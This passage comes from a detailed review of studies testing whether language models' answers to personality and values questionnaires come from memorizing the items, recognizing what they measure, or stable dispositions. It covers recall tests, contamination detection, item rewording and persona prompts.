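The recall scores do not follow the questionnaires' order of popularity, although the idea that they would is plausible. The models recited the SD-3 better than the more popular Moral Foundations Questionnaire, and the Big Five Inventory came third in the masked-word task. The scores fit the idea even less well when the definition baseline is subtracted from each average similarity. The SD-3, the least-cited instrument, then scores highest at +0.05, followed by the Big Five Inventory at +0.04, the PVQ-40 at −0.04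 and the Moral Foundations Questionnaire at −0.13.

Four instruments are too few to settle the question, especially since they also differ in format and length. Citation counts are also a crude measure. The count for the Big Five Inventory is for a 2007 paper on its ten-item short form, and a paper can cite an instrument without printing any of its items. It would be better to count the copies of each item in a public training corpus, then check whether a model trained on that corpus recalls the frequent items more often.

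### Almost no recall in Lithuanian

A much larger set of models recalled almost nothing in *Plausible but Not Valid* (Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė, 2026), a study of whether language models can replace human survey respondents. Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė gave 37 models the profiles of real Lithuanian employees and had the models complete three workplace questionnaires, in Lithuanian, as those employees. The questionnaires measure work performance, work engagement and attitudes towards change. They then scored how closely the models' answers resembled those of 263 real employees, including how the answers were distributed and how the items correlated.

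A model might do well on this score because it has memorized the questionnaires, so the researchers tested recall. They asked the model for an item by its number, and they also showed it an item and asked for the next one. They then counted the single-character changes needed to turn the output into the real item (the edit distance) and adjusted for length. They treated an adjusted distance of 0.30 or less as recall.

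The highest recall rate was 4.7%, for Qwen3.5 397B, and 22 of the 37 models recalled nothing. The GPT-5.4 and Claude models usually answered that they did not know. Several Gemini models invented believable items that had little in common with the real ones. Some successes may be lucky guesses, because some items are very short, such as "Aš nemėgstu pokyčių" ("I don't like changes").

The correlation between a model's recall rate and its similarity to the human data was −0.04. Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė conclude that word-for-word memory of the Lithuanian items does not explain the models' scores. The low recall rates are enough to justify that conclusion. The correlation adds little evidence, because recall rates were zero for most models and below 5% for the rest. With so little variation, the correlation would probably have been close to zero even if memorization did help.

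The researchers acknowledge that they cannot rule out exposure to the English versions. One GLM model could not produce the Lithuanian items of the performance questionnaire, but it correctly stated that there are 18 and began to list them in English, starting with "I worked efficiently". Knowledge of an English item could easily affect a model's answer to the translation. When the researchers gave models the same profiles in both languages, the answers correlated at 0.89 on average. This shows that changing the language is not enough to make a questionnaire unfamiliar, but it is not evidence of memorization, since a good translation should receive similar answers anyway.

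Even if their recall rates are low, the models may still have learned something from Lithuanian texts about these questionnaires, because models often learn facts without memorizing the documents that contain them. This observation is the starting point of *FictionalQA* (2025), a dataset for studying memorization.

The Lithuanian and Korean results are compatible with those from Seoul's English questionnaires because some of the texts circulate much more widely than others. The Lithuanian items come from a master's thesis, while the Big Five Inventory is on many websites.

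### Recall in the models of 2026

No published study seems to have tested whether the models of 2026 can recall a value questionnaire. The newest models in the Seoul study, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, date from 2025. The riddles in *The Riddle Riddle* are a reasonable stand-in because they are also short English texts with many copies online. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro completed 43% of them almost word for word, and several other models, including GPT-5.4, completed between 27% and 30%. Qwen3.5 397B completed only 3% this way, although it closely paraphrased many others. The same model had the highest recall rate in the Lithuanian study, so rates of a few percent are a poor basis for ranking models. The riddle test had no unpublished riddles as a control, and some endings may be easy to guess. Still, its results give no reason to think that newer models have stopped memorizing short,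 popular texts.

Asking a model whether it knows a text is less reliable. In *Automated reproducibility assessments in the social and behavioral sciences* (2026), Claude Opus 4.7 reported that it recalled 14 of 180 research papers. When asked for the size of each paper's main effect, it recalled no value within 0.20 of the right one. *GenPT* asked models whether they had seen a test picture before, and the same doubt applies to their answers. It also asked which numbered card of the test a picture came from, which is a better question because the answer can be checked.

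### Other ways to detect exposure

*Data Contamination Report from the 2024 CONDA Shared Task* (Sainz, García-Ferrero and colleagues, 2024) divides methods of detecting contamination into those that search the training data and those that examine the model's output, which include recall tests. Three alternatives to recall tests could also work for value questionnaires, though nobody seems to have published an attempt.

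One method is to search a public training corpus for the items. Common rules count a text as present if 13 consecutive words or 50 consecutive characters match. Most Big Five items are too short for either rule, and a search for "is reserved" would return unrelated pages, such as restaurant pages that mention a reserved table. Researchers would have to search for two neighbouring items at once. PVQ portraits are long enough to search for one by one. Anand searched this way for 346 maths problems in the training data of OLMo 2, using 15 words from the middle of each problem, and found 183 of them.

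Such a search proves only that the text was available to the model. *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (2026) makes the same point about exam questions that are widely available online. When Anand tested the newer Olmo 3, it appeared to recall 1 of the 28 problems that occurred in a large collection of web text, and 16 of the 163 that the search had not found. The apparent recall therefore came more from predictable endings than from exposure. However, the searched corpus only approximated Olmo 3's training data. Outsiders cannot run the search for GPT-5 or Claude because the companies do not publish their training data.

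Another option is a quiz in which the model has to pick out the original item from among several reworded copies. With three copies, a random guess would be right 25% of the time. The quiz suits short items, and the model doesn't have to recite anything, so item numbers don't matter and refusals should be rarer. But the original may stand out because it reads more naturally than the copies, and some models tend to pick the first option. Researchers would need to shuffle the options and run the same quiz on unpublished items, with the same writer producing the reworded copies for both sets.

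Membership inference uses the probabilities a model assigns to a text to judge whether the text was in its training data. If the text is much more predictable to the model than expected, it probably was. It is hard to know how predictable a text should be, however. One of the simplest methods, Zlib, compares the model's probabilities with how much an ordinary compression program can shrink the text, so that a text isn't taken for training data just because it is repetitive.

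*OLMo-Detect* (Shi, Xiang and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 such methods on OLMo 2 models, using training texts and unseen texts matched for vocabulary and, where possible, date and quality. It reports the AUC, the probability that a method gives a random training text a higher score than a random unseen one. Guessing gives 0.5, and the best methods, including Zlib, reached only 0.68. Detection was easiest for curated maths problems. For texts from pretraining, the stage at which a model would most likely meet a questionnaire on a university website, Zlib averaged 0.59. When the training and unseen texts differed in style or date, the results of some methods shifted by as much as 0.42. This would be a serious problem in a test that compared a questionnaire from the 1990s with items written in 2026. The methods also need the model's token probabilities, which many commercial services do not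 provide in full.

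## Recognizing what an item measures without remembering it

Construct recognition is the ability to tell from an item's text what it measures. Someone who has never heard of Schwartz can tell that a portrait of a person who wants everyone in the world treated equally is about equality. A model can have this ability without being able to recall the item, and vice versa. In *Quantifying Data Contamination in Psychometric Evaluations of LLMs*, Llama 3.1 70B refused 93% of requests to recite a PVQ-40 portrait, and the few texts it produced had an average similarity of 0.07 to the real ones. But when given a portrait and the names of the ten values, the model usually picked the right value.

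Many questionnaire items are transparent, meaning that their wording shows which construct they measure. The imaginary recognizing model relied on this when it gave the approved answer to a portrait it had never seen, and it would do the same with any new item that was just as transparent.

### Matching items, scoring options and hitting a target

Besides its two recall tasks, *Quantifying Data Contamination in Psychometric Evaluations of LLMs* has three tasks that show the item to the model. In the matching task, the model gets the name of the instrument, one item and a list of constructs, and has to name the construct that the item measures. The researchers score the answers with F1, which combines two proportions for each construct. P is the share of the items the model assigned to the construct that really belong to it, and R is the share of the construct's items that the model found:

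F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

The average F1 over 21 models and four instruments was 0.94, where 1 is perfect and random guessing among the five personality traits would give 0.2. A model can match "Is talkative" with extraversion without remembering the Big Five Inventory, though the researchers count such matching as a form of memorization. The matching scores also do not follow the recall scores. Models recited the Moral Foundations Questionnaire worst of the four instruments, yet their F1 on it was 0.95. Their lowest F1 was 0.91 on the PVQ-40, although they filled in its missing words best. Its items were probably harder to match because it has ten constructs, some of which, such as conformity and tradition, are close in meaning.

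In the scoring task, the model sees an item, its construct and the answer options, and has to give the number of points each option is worth. The prompt also tells the model to reverse the scores if the item requires it. For "Is reserved" and extraversion, strong agreement is worth 1 point and strong disagreement 5, which anyone can work out from the meaning of the words. The models' answers were off by 0.44 points on average, and GPT-5's by 0.01. Random guesses would be off by 1.60 points on a five-point scale and 1.94 on a six-point scale.

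Some of the errors in this task probably have little to do with memory. Llama 3.1 405B was off by 2.25 points on the Big Five Inventory, which is worse than guessing. A model that scored every item backwards would be off by 2.4, so Llama most likely reversed the scale. Across models, the errors were largest on the Moral Foundations Questionnaire (0.70), perhaps because the prompt states that all scores are positive integers, but that questionnaire's scale starts at 0.

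In the target task, the prompt names a score and the model has to choose the option that produces it. For example, to score 5 on extraversion with the item "Is reserved", the model should disagree strongly. The targets were the lowest, middle and highest scores. The models missed the target by 0.45 points on average, compared with 1.73 or 2.17 for random choices, depending on the scale.

The researchers expected models to hit their target scores if they had memorized the items and the scoring procedure. The ranking of the models suggests that reasoning matters more. The eight lowest errors all come from GPT-5, Qwen3 and GLM-4.5 models, which can work through a problem step by step before they answer. Qwen3 14B's recitation of the PVQ-40 scored 0.19 for accuracy, below the 0.41 that a generic definition would score, but the model hit every target on that questionnaire. GPT-4o's recitation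 scored 0.42, yet it missed its targets by 0.86 points.

The three tasks do show that many models could produce almost any profile on request. A researcher could test whether a model has memorized the scoring key by withholding an item's text and asking, for example, which trait item 21 of the Big Five Inventory measures and whether it is reverse-keyed. The researcher could also use items whose official construct would surprise most readers, such as the PVQ-40 item on disliking mess, which is scored as security. A model that gets such items right much more often than people who don't know the theory has probably learned the key. GPT-5's F1 of 0.99 on the PVQ-40 may well come from having learned the key, but the study has no human scores to compare it with.

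### Questionnaire answers and replies to users

If a model's answers depend on recognizing the construct, they may not match its behaviour where the construct is harder to recognize. Song, Choi and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Human Psychometric Questionnaires Mischaracterize LLM Behavior* by comparing questionnaire scores with the replies that models are likely to give to users. The first version of this study, from September 2025, was titled *Established Psychometric vs. Ecologically Valid Questionnaires* and listed Choi as first author, so the two versions count as one piece of evidence.

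The replies come from an earlier dataset by the same group at Seoul National University. Han, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *Value Portrait*, collected 104 queries from chatbot conversations, a Reddit forum about personal conflicts and the advice column Dear Abby. They first had GPT-4o write responses meant to express particular values, but only 11.25% matched the intended value. So they had GPT-4o write five varied responses to each query, and 681 people rated how similar the responses were to their own thoughts. The same people filled in the PVQ-21 and a ten-item version of the Big Five Inventory. A response counts as a power item if its similarity ratings correlated with people's power scores at 0.30 or higher. The tags therefore don't depend on anyone's opinion of what a text expresses.

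Song and colleagues gave long and short versions of the PVQ and the Big Five Inventory to eight open-weight models from the Gemma 3, Qwen2.5, Qwen3 and GPT-OSS families. They then calculated how probable each model found the responses in the dataset. If P(r | q) is the probability that a model answers query q with exactly the text r, its score for a construct is

score = average over queries of (average of log P(r | q) over the responses tagged with the construct)

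The logarithm turns tiny probabilities into manageable numbers. A high score means the model is relatively likely to produce responses that appeal to people with that value or trait.

The researchers compared the resulting rankings of values and traits with Spearman's correlation, which is 1 for identical rankings and around 0 for unrelated ones. For the last two columns, they divided the log-probability by the length of the response, because longer texts are usually less probable.

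| Rankings compared | Values | Traits | Values, adjusted for length | Traits, adjusted for length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long and short questionnaire | 0.74 | 0.77 | 0.74 | 0.77 |
| Replies and long questionnaire | 0.31 | 0.26 | −0.04 | 0.17 |
| Replies and short questionnaire | 0.28 | 0.11 | −0.16 | 0.14 |

Scores from the two questionnaires agree with each other much better than either set agrees with the replies. This comparison is slightly unfair because the long and short forms share items and an answer scale. But agreement with the replies is low regardless, and for values it disappears after adjusting for length. It also varies between models. Without the adjustment, the correlation between the replies and the PVQ-40 ranges from 0.72 for Qwen2.5 72B to −0.08 for Qwen3 30B.

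People's questionnaire scores predict which of these responses they identify with, but only slightly. When Song and colleagues tagged the responses using some of the raters and tested the tags on the others, the link between a person's values and their rating of a single response was statistically clear but tiny (a partial correlation of 0.06). Averaging over many responses should strengthen it. Still, a low correlation in models is a less serious problem than it would be if the human link were strong.

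### Consistency between items for the same construct

A model that recognizes the constructs and gives the approved answer each time would rate all four benevolence portraits highly and all three power portraits low. A model that cares about benevolence and not power would give the same ratings. Researchers often treat consistent answers as a sign of stable values, but consistent answers alone can't distinguish between these two explanations.

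Song and colleagues measure this consistency with η² (eta squared), the share of the variance in item scores explained by which construct each item belongs to. If a model gives 6 to every benevolence item and 2 to every power item, the construct explains all the variance and η² is 1. If it gives both groups a mixture of 2s and 6s, the construct explains little and η² is low. Even random groups of items differ slightly in their averages, so η² is rarely exactly 0. With K constructs and N items, the value expected by chance is (K − 1)/(N − 1), which is 0.231 for the PVQ-40 and 0.093 for the Big Five Inventory.

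The eight models averaged 0.526 on the PVQ-40 and 0.492 on the Big Five Inventory, far above chance. η² for the probabilities of replies averaged about 0.04 for values and 0.02 for traits, no higher than chance. For example, two replies that both appeal to benevolent people were no more alike in probability than two replies picked at random.

To test whether models can tell what an item measures, the researchers paired each item with each construct and asked seven models whether the item measured it. The average F1 was 0.69 for the PVQ-40, 0.72 for the PVQ-21, 0.83 for the Big Five Inventory and 0.80 for its short form, but 0.09 for the queries and responses. A model that always answered "yes" would score about 0.18 on the PVQ-40 and roughly 0.1 on the queries and responses, so the models recognized almost nothing in the latter. The questionnaire scores are lower than in the matching task,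 probably because a model could say "yes" to several constructs for the same item.

An embedding model did nearly as well. It placed 77% to 81% of the questionnaire items closest to the definition of the right construct, but only 11% of the responses tagged with values and 26% of those tagged with traits. This is good evidence that the questionnaires' wording is enough to identify most constructs.

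The low scores for the queries and responses are harder to interpret, because some of the tags are probably wrong. The dataset has 520 responses and ten values, which makes 5,200 correlations, each based on about 46 people. Even if none of the responses were related to values, about 110 of those correlations would exceed 0.30 by chance. Song and colleagues use 286 value tags, so a sizeable minority may be accidental, and no reader could recognize those from the text. The tags do contain some information. When the researchers tagged the responses using half of the raters and tested the tags on the other half's ratings, η² for values was 0.084, compared with 0.023 by chance and 0.022 for the models' probabilities. For traits, the human ratings showed no clear structure either.

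The comparison also changes the answer format. On the questionnaires, a model picks a point on a scale, whereas for the replies the researchers calculate the probability of a whole text, which also depends on length, style and vocabulary. These could easily outweigh the influence of values. There is some evidence that the format matters. Han and colleagues had 44 models rate the same kind of responses from 1 to 6, and the ratings for each value agreed closely with each other, with a Cronbach's alpha between 0.76 for tradition and 0.96 for power. At least by that measure, models can be consistent about material in which they don't recognize the construct. However, alpha rises with the number of items, and it will also be high if some models give higher ratings than others to everything. A better comparison would calculate η² from each model's ratings of the responses, which would change only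 the format and not the items.

### Making the items less transparent

Song and colleagues also kept the rating scale but rewrote all 84 items of the PVQ-40 and the Big Five Inventory to make the construct less obvious, while trying to preserve what each item measured and whether it was reverse-keyed. They mostly replaced abstract words with descriptions of behaviour. For example, "Tends to be lazy" became leaving the laundry until there is nothing left to wear. The portrait of the person who wants to be rich now describes someone who wants their bank balance to grow every year and wants a house, car and watch that most people could never afford.

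| | PVQ-40, original | PVQ-40, rewritten | Big Five Inventory, original | Big Five Inventory, rewritten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recognition by the models (F1) | 0.70 | 0.63 | 0.85 | 0.68 |
| Items the embedding model matched correctly | 77.5% | 42.5% | 77.3% | 47.7% |
| Consistency (η²) | 0.526 | 0.432 | 0.492 | 0.241 |
| η² expected by chance | 0.231 | 0.231 | 0.093 | 0.093 |
| Rank agreement with the replies | 0.31 | 0.42 | 0.26 | 0.46 |

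On the Big Five Inventory, the rewriting removed about 63% of the consistency above chance, and consistency fell in all eight models (p = .004, the smallest value possible with eight models). On the PVQ-40, it removed about 32%, and η² fell in five models and rose in three. A drop at least that large would arise by chance about 8% of the time (p = .078), so the PVQ-40 result is only suggestive.

One likely reason for the weaker effect is that the rewritten portraits still make it fairly obvious which value they measure. The rewritten religious portrait describes someone who attends services every week, keeps the fasts and prays before big decisions, which is easy to link to tradition. The models recognized the PVQ-40 values almost as well as before. Their recognition of the Big Five traits fell more, and so did their consistency on those traits, as one would expect if consistency depends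 on recognition.

The main problem is that the rewriting made the items both less familiar and less transparent. The original items are all over the internet and the new ones are not, so a model might answer the new ones less consistently because it doesn't remember them, rather than because it has more trouble telling what they measure. Separating the two explanations would take items that are unfamiliar but as transparent as the originals.

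The rewriting also made the items narrower. Doing laundry on time, for example, is a weak sign of being hard-working, because many lazy people do it to have clean shirts and many hard-working people put it off. Human answers to such specific items would probably be less consistent too, but Song and colleagues report no human answers to them. The new items also may not all measure their intended constructs. In the same group's earlier work, only 11.25% of the responses that GPT-4o wrote to express a value passed the test with human raters.

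The results suggest that memory isn't the whole explanation. The models ranked the values in much the same order on the rewritten portraits as on the originals, with a correlation of 0.72, about as high as the agreement between the PVQ-40 and the PVQ-21. If memorized answers had determined the ranking, completely new wording should have changed it more.

Qwen3 235B is also in *Quantifying Data Contamination in Psychometric Evaluations of LLMs*, though possibly in a different version. Its recitations of the PVQ-40 were no closer to the real portraits than generic definitions were, and it filled in only 30% of the missing words, compared with an average of 57%. Yet its η² was 0.580 on the original portraits and 0.607 on the rewritten ones. The model answered about as consistently on the rewritten portraits as on the originals, even though it couldn't recall the items.

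### Before and after instruction tuning

Instruction tuning might teach a model to give the approved answer whenever it recognizes the construct. To test this, Song and colleagues compared four models with their base versions, which had only been pretrained. Base models cannot reliably fill in a questionnaire, so the researchers used the probabilities that both versions assigned to the numbered answer options. The resulting η² values are not directly comparable with the earlier ones.

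| Items | Base models (η²) | Instruction-tuned models (η²) |
|---|---|---|
| PVQ-40, original | 0.417 | 0.613 |
| PVQ-40, rewritten | 0.453 | 0.447 |
| Big Five Inventory, original | 0.379 | 0.361 |
| Big Five Inventory, rewritten | 0.192 | 0.163 |

Instruction tuning made all four models more consistent on the original PVQ-40, but on average it did not change their consistency on the rewritten version. The gain was smaller on the rewritten portraits for every model (p = .0625, the lowest possible value with four pairs). The researchers conclude that instruction tuning strengthens value-specific answers when the value is easy to recognize.

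Base models have already processed the pretraining text, so if familiarity alone made answers consistent, they should do better on the original portraits than on the rewritten ones. On average they did slightly worse, because Gemma 3 4B scored 0.194 on the originals and 0.457 on the rewritten portraits. The other three models did better on the originals, but by less than 0.09. Exposure in pretraining therefore seems to have had little effect on its own. The models may still have memorized the portraits and learned to use what they remembered through instruction tuning, or the tuning data itself may have contained the questionnaire.

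On the Big Five Inventory, by contrast, the base models were already about twice as consistent on the original items as on the rewritten ones, and instruction tuning did not widen the gap. Memorization in pretraining would explain this, and other models do recall the inventory better than the PVQ-40. But base models can also recognize what a transparent item measures, and the rewriting made the Big Five traits considerably harder to recognize, which could explain the gap too. Four pairs of models are too few to tell which explanation is right.

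Instruction tuning also raised the questionnaire scores for benevolence, universalism and agreeableness in 11 of 12 comparisons, by 0.88 points on average. That fits Salecha and colleagues' finding that models lean towards flattering answers. The corresponding scores for the replies rose in seven comparisons and fell in five. Training changed the replies in similar ways across the four models, but the values that rose in the replies mostly differed from those that rose on the questionnaire.

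### Answering as someone else

Researchers often tell a model to answer as a member of some group to see whether its answers shift as that group's would. Song and colleagues used eight such personas, including men, women, people aged 80 or over and people on the political right, with seven of the models. They used cosine similarity to compare the shifts in the ten value scores with real differences among 37,398 respondents to the European Social Survey. The similarity is negative if the model's scores shift in the opposite direction to the group's.

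The average was 0.60 for the PVQ-40, 0.47 for the PVQ-21 and −0.03 for the replies. On the PVQ-40, the models did best on age (0.95 for people aged 20 to 39) and worst on women (0.06) and university graduates (0.10). They also exaggerated the shifts on the questionnaires, making them more than three times as large as the human shifts, relative to the spread of the ten value scores.

A model could produce these results by recognizing what each portrait measures, without any deeper ability to take on a persona. When asked to answer as an 80-year-old, it can tell that a portrait is about tradition and agree with it, because old people have a reputation for being traditional. The model's answers matched people's better on the PVQ-40 than on the PVQ-21, which is the version the survey uses. This is evidence against the model having memorized each group's answers from the survey's published results,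 since that should have made the match better on the PVQ-21.

For the replies, the similarity was −0.59 for men and +0.62 for women, and −0.69 for the right and +0.65 for the left. Men and women differ from the overall average in opposite directions, so these figures suggest that both personas shifted the replies in roughly the same direction. Adding a persona to the prompt changed the probabilities, but it didn't seem to matter much which persona it was.

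The change of answer format is unlikely to explain all of this. Han and colleagues used the ordinary six-point scale with less transparent items and a different model, and the results still did not match the human data. They had GPT-4o rate the responses in their dataset as a man and as a woman. It scored 0.58 points higher on tradition as a man than as a woman, whereas in the human data women score 0.11 points higher than men. The model also failed to reproduce the steady rise of tradition, conformity and security with age.

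### Correlations between values

Schwartz's circle of values offers another way to check whether a model's answers are consistent, because people's scores for neighbouring values tend to rise and fall together. *Do LLMs Have Consistent Values?* (Rozen, Bezalel and colleagues, 2025) tested whether models' answers have the same structure, using the PVQ-RR, a 57-item version of the questionnaire that divides the ten values into 19 narrower ones with three items each. Six models, including GPT-4 and Gemini 1.0 Pro, completed it 300 times for each combination of five prompts and two temperatures.

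For each model and prompt, the researchers calculated the correlations between the 19 values across the 300 runs. They turned these correlations into a map on which strongly correlated values lie close together, and rotated it to fit a map based on 53,472 people from 49 cultural groups. The sum of the squared distances between matching points measures how much the two maps differ.

With the plain instructions, the maps had little in common. At temperature zero, the difference was 0.92 for GPT-4 and 0.87 for Gemini. It fell to 0.23 and 0.11 when the researchers told the model to answer as a person with a particular value, such as "obeying all rules and laws", a method they call value anchoring. This usually worked better than giving the model a name, an age and occupation, or a short biography, but for Gemma 2 27B at the higher temperature, an age, gender, occupation and hobby worked slightly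 better (0.15 against 0.17).

Rozen and colleagues also found that when a prompt anchors a model by naming a value, the model rates that value highest, its neighbours fairly high, and values further round the circle progressively lower. They suggest that models implicitly understand how human values fit together, which they may have learned in pretraining or in later training.

Knowledge of Schwartz's theory could produce the same result. His circle of values appears in many articles and textbooks. A model that has to answer as someone who obeys all rules could recognize the portraits about stimulation, recall that stimulation conflicts with conformity, and rate them low without holding any of these values. It would not even need the theory, since most people know that those who follow rules strictly tend to dislike risk. The anchors are also worded similarly to the items. One anchor is about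 helping and caring for the wellbeing of those who are close, and one portrait describes a person who finds it important to take care of people he or she is close to.

The anchoring results can't show what a model itself values, because the researchers chose the values. The runs differ mainly in which anchor the prompt contained, so the correlations reflect how the model plays 19 different characters. The failure with plain instructions is not strong evidence against consistent values, because correlations depend on variation and those answers barely varied from run to run.

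GPT-4's answers to the plain prompt are better evidence about contamination. It ranked obedience to rules first, where people rank it 16th, and caring for close people 18th, where people rank it first. If GPT-4 had been reproducing the published human ranking, it should have put caring for close people near the top.

A better test of whether a model relies on the theory would look at where human answers depart from it. Real correlations never form a perfect circle, so some pairs of values will be more or less closely related than their positions predict. An anchored model that follows the human data in those cases has probably learned something about people beyond the textbook diagram, while one that follows the circle is more likely to be applying Schwartz's theory. Rozen and colleagues' data, which include all the models' answers, would be enough for a first attempt.

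## Rewording known items

A simple test for memorized wording is to reword an item without changing its meaning. For example, the Moral Foundations Questionnaire includes the statement "Chastity is an important and valuable virtue," which could be reworded as "Maintaining sexual purity is an essential and precious virtue." A model should answer both versions the same way if its answer comes from a general attitude to chastity, and differently if its answer depends on having memorized the original sentence.

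The test needs no access to the training data, but neither a changed answer nor an unchanged one is conclusive. An answer may change because the model memorized the original wording, but also because the new sentence means something slightly different. For example, "essential" is stronger than "important", so a person could honestly agree more with the item that says "important". The model's answer may also change with any rewording, whether or not the model has seen the item before.

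If a model gives the same answer to a reworded item, the original may still have been in its training data. The model may have learned the item's content rather than its wording, or the reworded version may have been in the training data too. The model may also recognize the construct being measured and give the approved answer both times. An unchanged answer is therefore evidence only against contamination in which the answer depends on the exact wording.

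### Desirable answers to reworded items

In *Large Language Models Show Human-like Social Desirability Biases in Survey Responses*, Salecha, Ireland and colleagues (2024) used rewording to check whether memorized items explained a bias they had found. They gave a 100-item Big Five questionnaire to then-current models, such as GPT-4, Claude 3 and Llama 3, in batches of 1 to 20 items. They used a new session for each batch, so the model had no access to earlier batches.

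Scores became more flattering as the number of items per prompt increased. On a five-point scale, GPT-4's neuroticism fell from 2.87 with one item per prompt to 2.02 with 20, and its conscientiousness rose from 3.25 to 4.20. The average shift across the five traits was 1.20 human standard deviations, enough to move an average person above about 88% of the population. Going from 1 to 10 items per prompt shifted Llama 3's scores by 0.98 standard deviations and Llama 2's by only 0.18.

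Salecha and colleagues think models adjust their answers when the prompt looks like a personality test. Given five randomly chosen items, GPT-4, Claude 3 and Llama 3 identified them as part of a personality survey more than 90% of the time, while GPT-3.5 did so 45% of the time. Telling GPT-4 that it was taking a Big Five test had about the same effect as showing it five items at once.

The researchers then reworded the items by hand and found a similar bias. This counts against word-for-word memory, because a model that retrieved a stored answer for each sentence should have lost access to those answers. Stored answers to individual items also cannot explain why the score changed between small and large batches, since each item had the same wording in both. Shuffling the items made little difference, which counts against the possibility that a model had stored the whole questionnaire as one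 long text and recalled it more easily from 20 items in a row than from one.

A model may still recognize a personality test after its items have been reworded. A reworded extraversion item is still plainly about being sociable, and a page of such items still looks like a personality test.

The bias did shrink when the researchers reverse-keyed every item by adding negations. GPT-4's shift fell from 1.22 to 0.54 standard deviations, so part of the original shift may have come from a tendency to agree. The rest remained even when the flattering answer was to disagree.

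### How hard it is to disguise a text

To rule out recognition as well, a researcher would have to reword a text until the model can no longer identify what kind of text it is. *The Pluralistic Moral Gap* (Russo, Röttger and colleagues, 2025) tried this with 22,451 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. The researchers had GPT-4o-mini retell each post without the forum's jargon and structure, then asked it three times whether the new version appeared to come from that forum. They kept only the 1,618 posts (7.2%) that it never flagged. At that rate, about three of the PVQ-40's 40 portraits would pass this test.

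Russo and colleagues wanted to prevent memorized judgments, but the posts dated from after the model's training cutoff. GPT-4o-mini could not have memorized them and must have relied on the kind of story they told. The figure probably exaggerates how hard it is to disguise a post, because the question named the forum and the study had no control measuring how often the model would flag everyday dilemmas from elsewhere, such as an advice column.

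Rewording an item often leaves in place the clues to the construct it measures. *When Respondents Are Scarce* (2026) measured this with text similarity. Items for the same construct are usually more similar to each other than to the rest of the questionnaire, and 83.7% of that difference remained after a rewording that preserved the meaning. The figure ranged from 24% to 135% across constructs, and values above 100% mean that rewording made a construct's items stand out even more. Researchers would therefore have to check recognition item by item.

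Some rewordings change too little to test even word-for-word memory. *Measuring the Machine* (2026) tests models on sets of paraphrased World Values Survey questions. One paraphrase, of the question about whether most people can be trusted, replaces "Generally speaking, would you say" with "Do you think" and keeps the last 18 words. A search for 13 matching words in a row would still find the original.

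### Reworded copies in training data

Even a thorough rewording may not be new to the model. In *Rethinking Benchmark and Contamination for Language Models with Rephrased Samples*, Yang, Chiang and colleagues (2023) trained Llama 2 13B on reworded questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects, and then tested it on the original questions. They chose rewordings that a search for matching words would not detect. The model's score rose from 54.8% to 85.9% when they reworded both the questions and the options, and to 89.9% when they reworded only the questions. Training on questions translated into Chinese also raised the score, to 80.9% and 93.7%.

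A model can therefore apply what it learns from one wording to another, so an answer that stays the same after rewording may still come from memory. The experiment is an extreme case, because the researchers trained the model on the test questions 16 times. Exam questions also have right answers to memorize, while a blank questionnaire has none.

Reworded copies of test items occur in ordinary training data. Yang and colleagues found that public pretraining collections contained copies of 8% to 18% of the problems in HumanEval, a programming test, and that some of these copies were reworded. A set of training examples written by GPT-3.5 contained reworded versions of 12.8% of the problems. For questionnaires, the equivalents include short forms, translations and imitations on quiz websites. Yang and colleagues also point out that a model trained on reworded copies will not complete the original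 text, so a recall test would miss this exposure.

### Whether the meaning stays the same

*Do Psychometric Tests Work for Large Language Models?* (Jung, Lutz and colleagues, 2025) reports the most detailed recent test with a values questionnaire. Jung and colleagues gave 17 models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro, the Moral Foundations Questionnaire and two questionnaires on sexism and racism. GPT-5 reworded every item, and two researchers corrected the new wording. Jung and colleagues note that the new versions also control for contamination, since they are not in any model's training data. The exact sentences were new at the time of the study, but the models may already have trained on similar content. The new items are now public, so later models may have trained on them too.

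Some of the new items differ from the old ones in strength. "Justice is the most important requirement for a society" became "For a good society, justice is essential", which is easier to accept because someone who puts freedom first can still agree. An item that called unequal inheritance "morally wrong" now calls it "unconscionable", which is harsher. In another item, "disgusting" became "vile", which suggests wickedness more than disgust, so the item may be a weaker measure of purity, the foundation it is meant to measure.

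Researchers can also deliberately change what an item measures. *MoVa* (2025) found that many items in the Moral Foundations Questionnaire and the Portrait Values Questionnaire measure several constructs, and it reworded items to remove the unwanted ones. A researcher who only wants to change an item's wording could easily change what it measures by accident.

Jung and colleagues gave both the original and the reworded items to 144 Americans and measured how often each person's answer stayed the same. Most models were about as consistent as the people were. Only four models fell below the human range in any run, all on the racism questionnaire. Few of the people can have memorized the original items, so their changed answers must have other causes, such as differences in meaning between the versions or carelessness. The same causes could explain the models' changed answers.

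The comparison is lenient towards the models because the human range excluded only statistical outliers. But the participants answered both versions in one session and may have remembered their first answers, which would make people look more consistent than they are.

### How much answers change without rewording

Jung and colleagues also made two changes that did not alter the items. They reversed the order of the answer options and replaced the colon after "Your answer" with a question mark. The table gives the share of answers that stayed the same, averaged over the 17 models.

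| Change | Moral Foundations Questionnaire | Sexism questionnaire | Racism questionnaire |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reworded items | 0.63 | 0.57 | 0.62 |
| Reversed answer options | 0.58 | 0.65 | 0.62 |
| Question mark instead of colon | 0.88 | 0.92 | 0.89 |

Rewording the Moral Foundations items changed 37% of the answers, while a single question mark changed 12%. Reversing the options changed 42%, although every item kept its familiar wording. The share of answers that stayed the same after rewording ranged from 41% for Gemma 3 12B to 85% for Centaur, a model trained on data from psychology experiments. For Gemini 2.5 Pro, 62% of answers stayed the same after the rewording and 67% after the question mark, so almost all of its instability appeared without any new words in the items.

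These figures do not measure how far the scores moved. A step from "strongly agree" to "moderately agree" counts as much as a complete reversal, and changes in opposite directions can cancel out in the average for a foundation. The study also used only one reworded version of each item, so it has no baseline for how much answers change between two new wordings.

Repeating the same prompt gives too low a baseline for how much answers change when a question is reworded. *Revealing what benchmark scores hide* (2026) asked four models factual questions in seven equivalent wordings, with five answers to each wording. In 11 of 12 combinations of model and test, answers to different wordings disagreed more than repeated answers to the same wording. On a test of common misconceptions, two answers by Qwen3 8B differed in correctness 6.6% of the time when the wording was the same and 17.2% of the time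 when it was different. A researcher who used the first figure as the baseline could mistake the other 10.6 percentage points for an effect of memorization.

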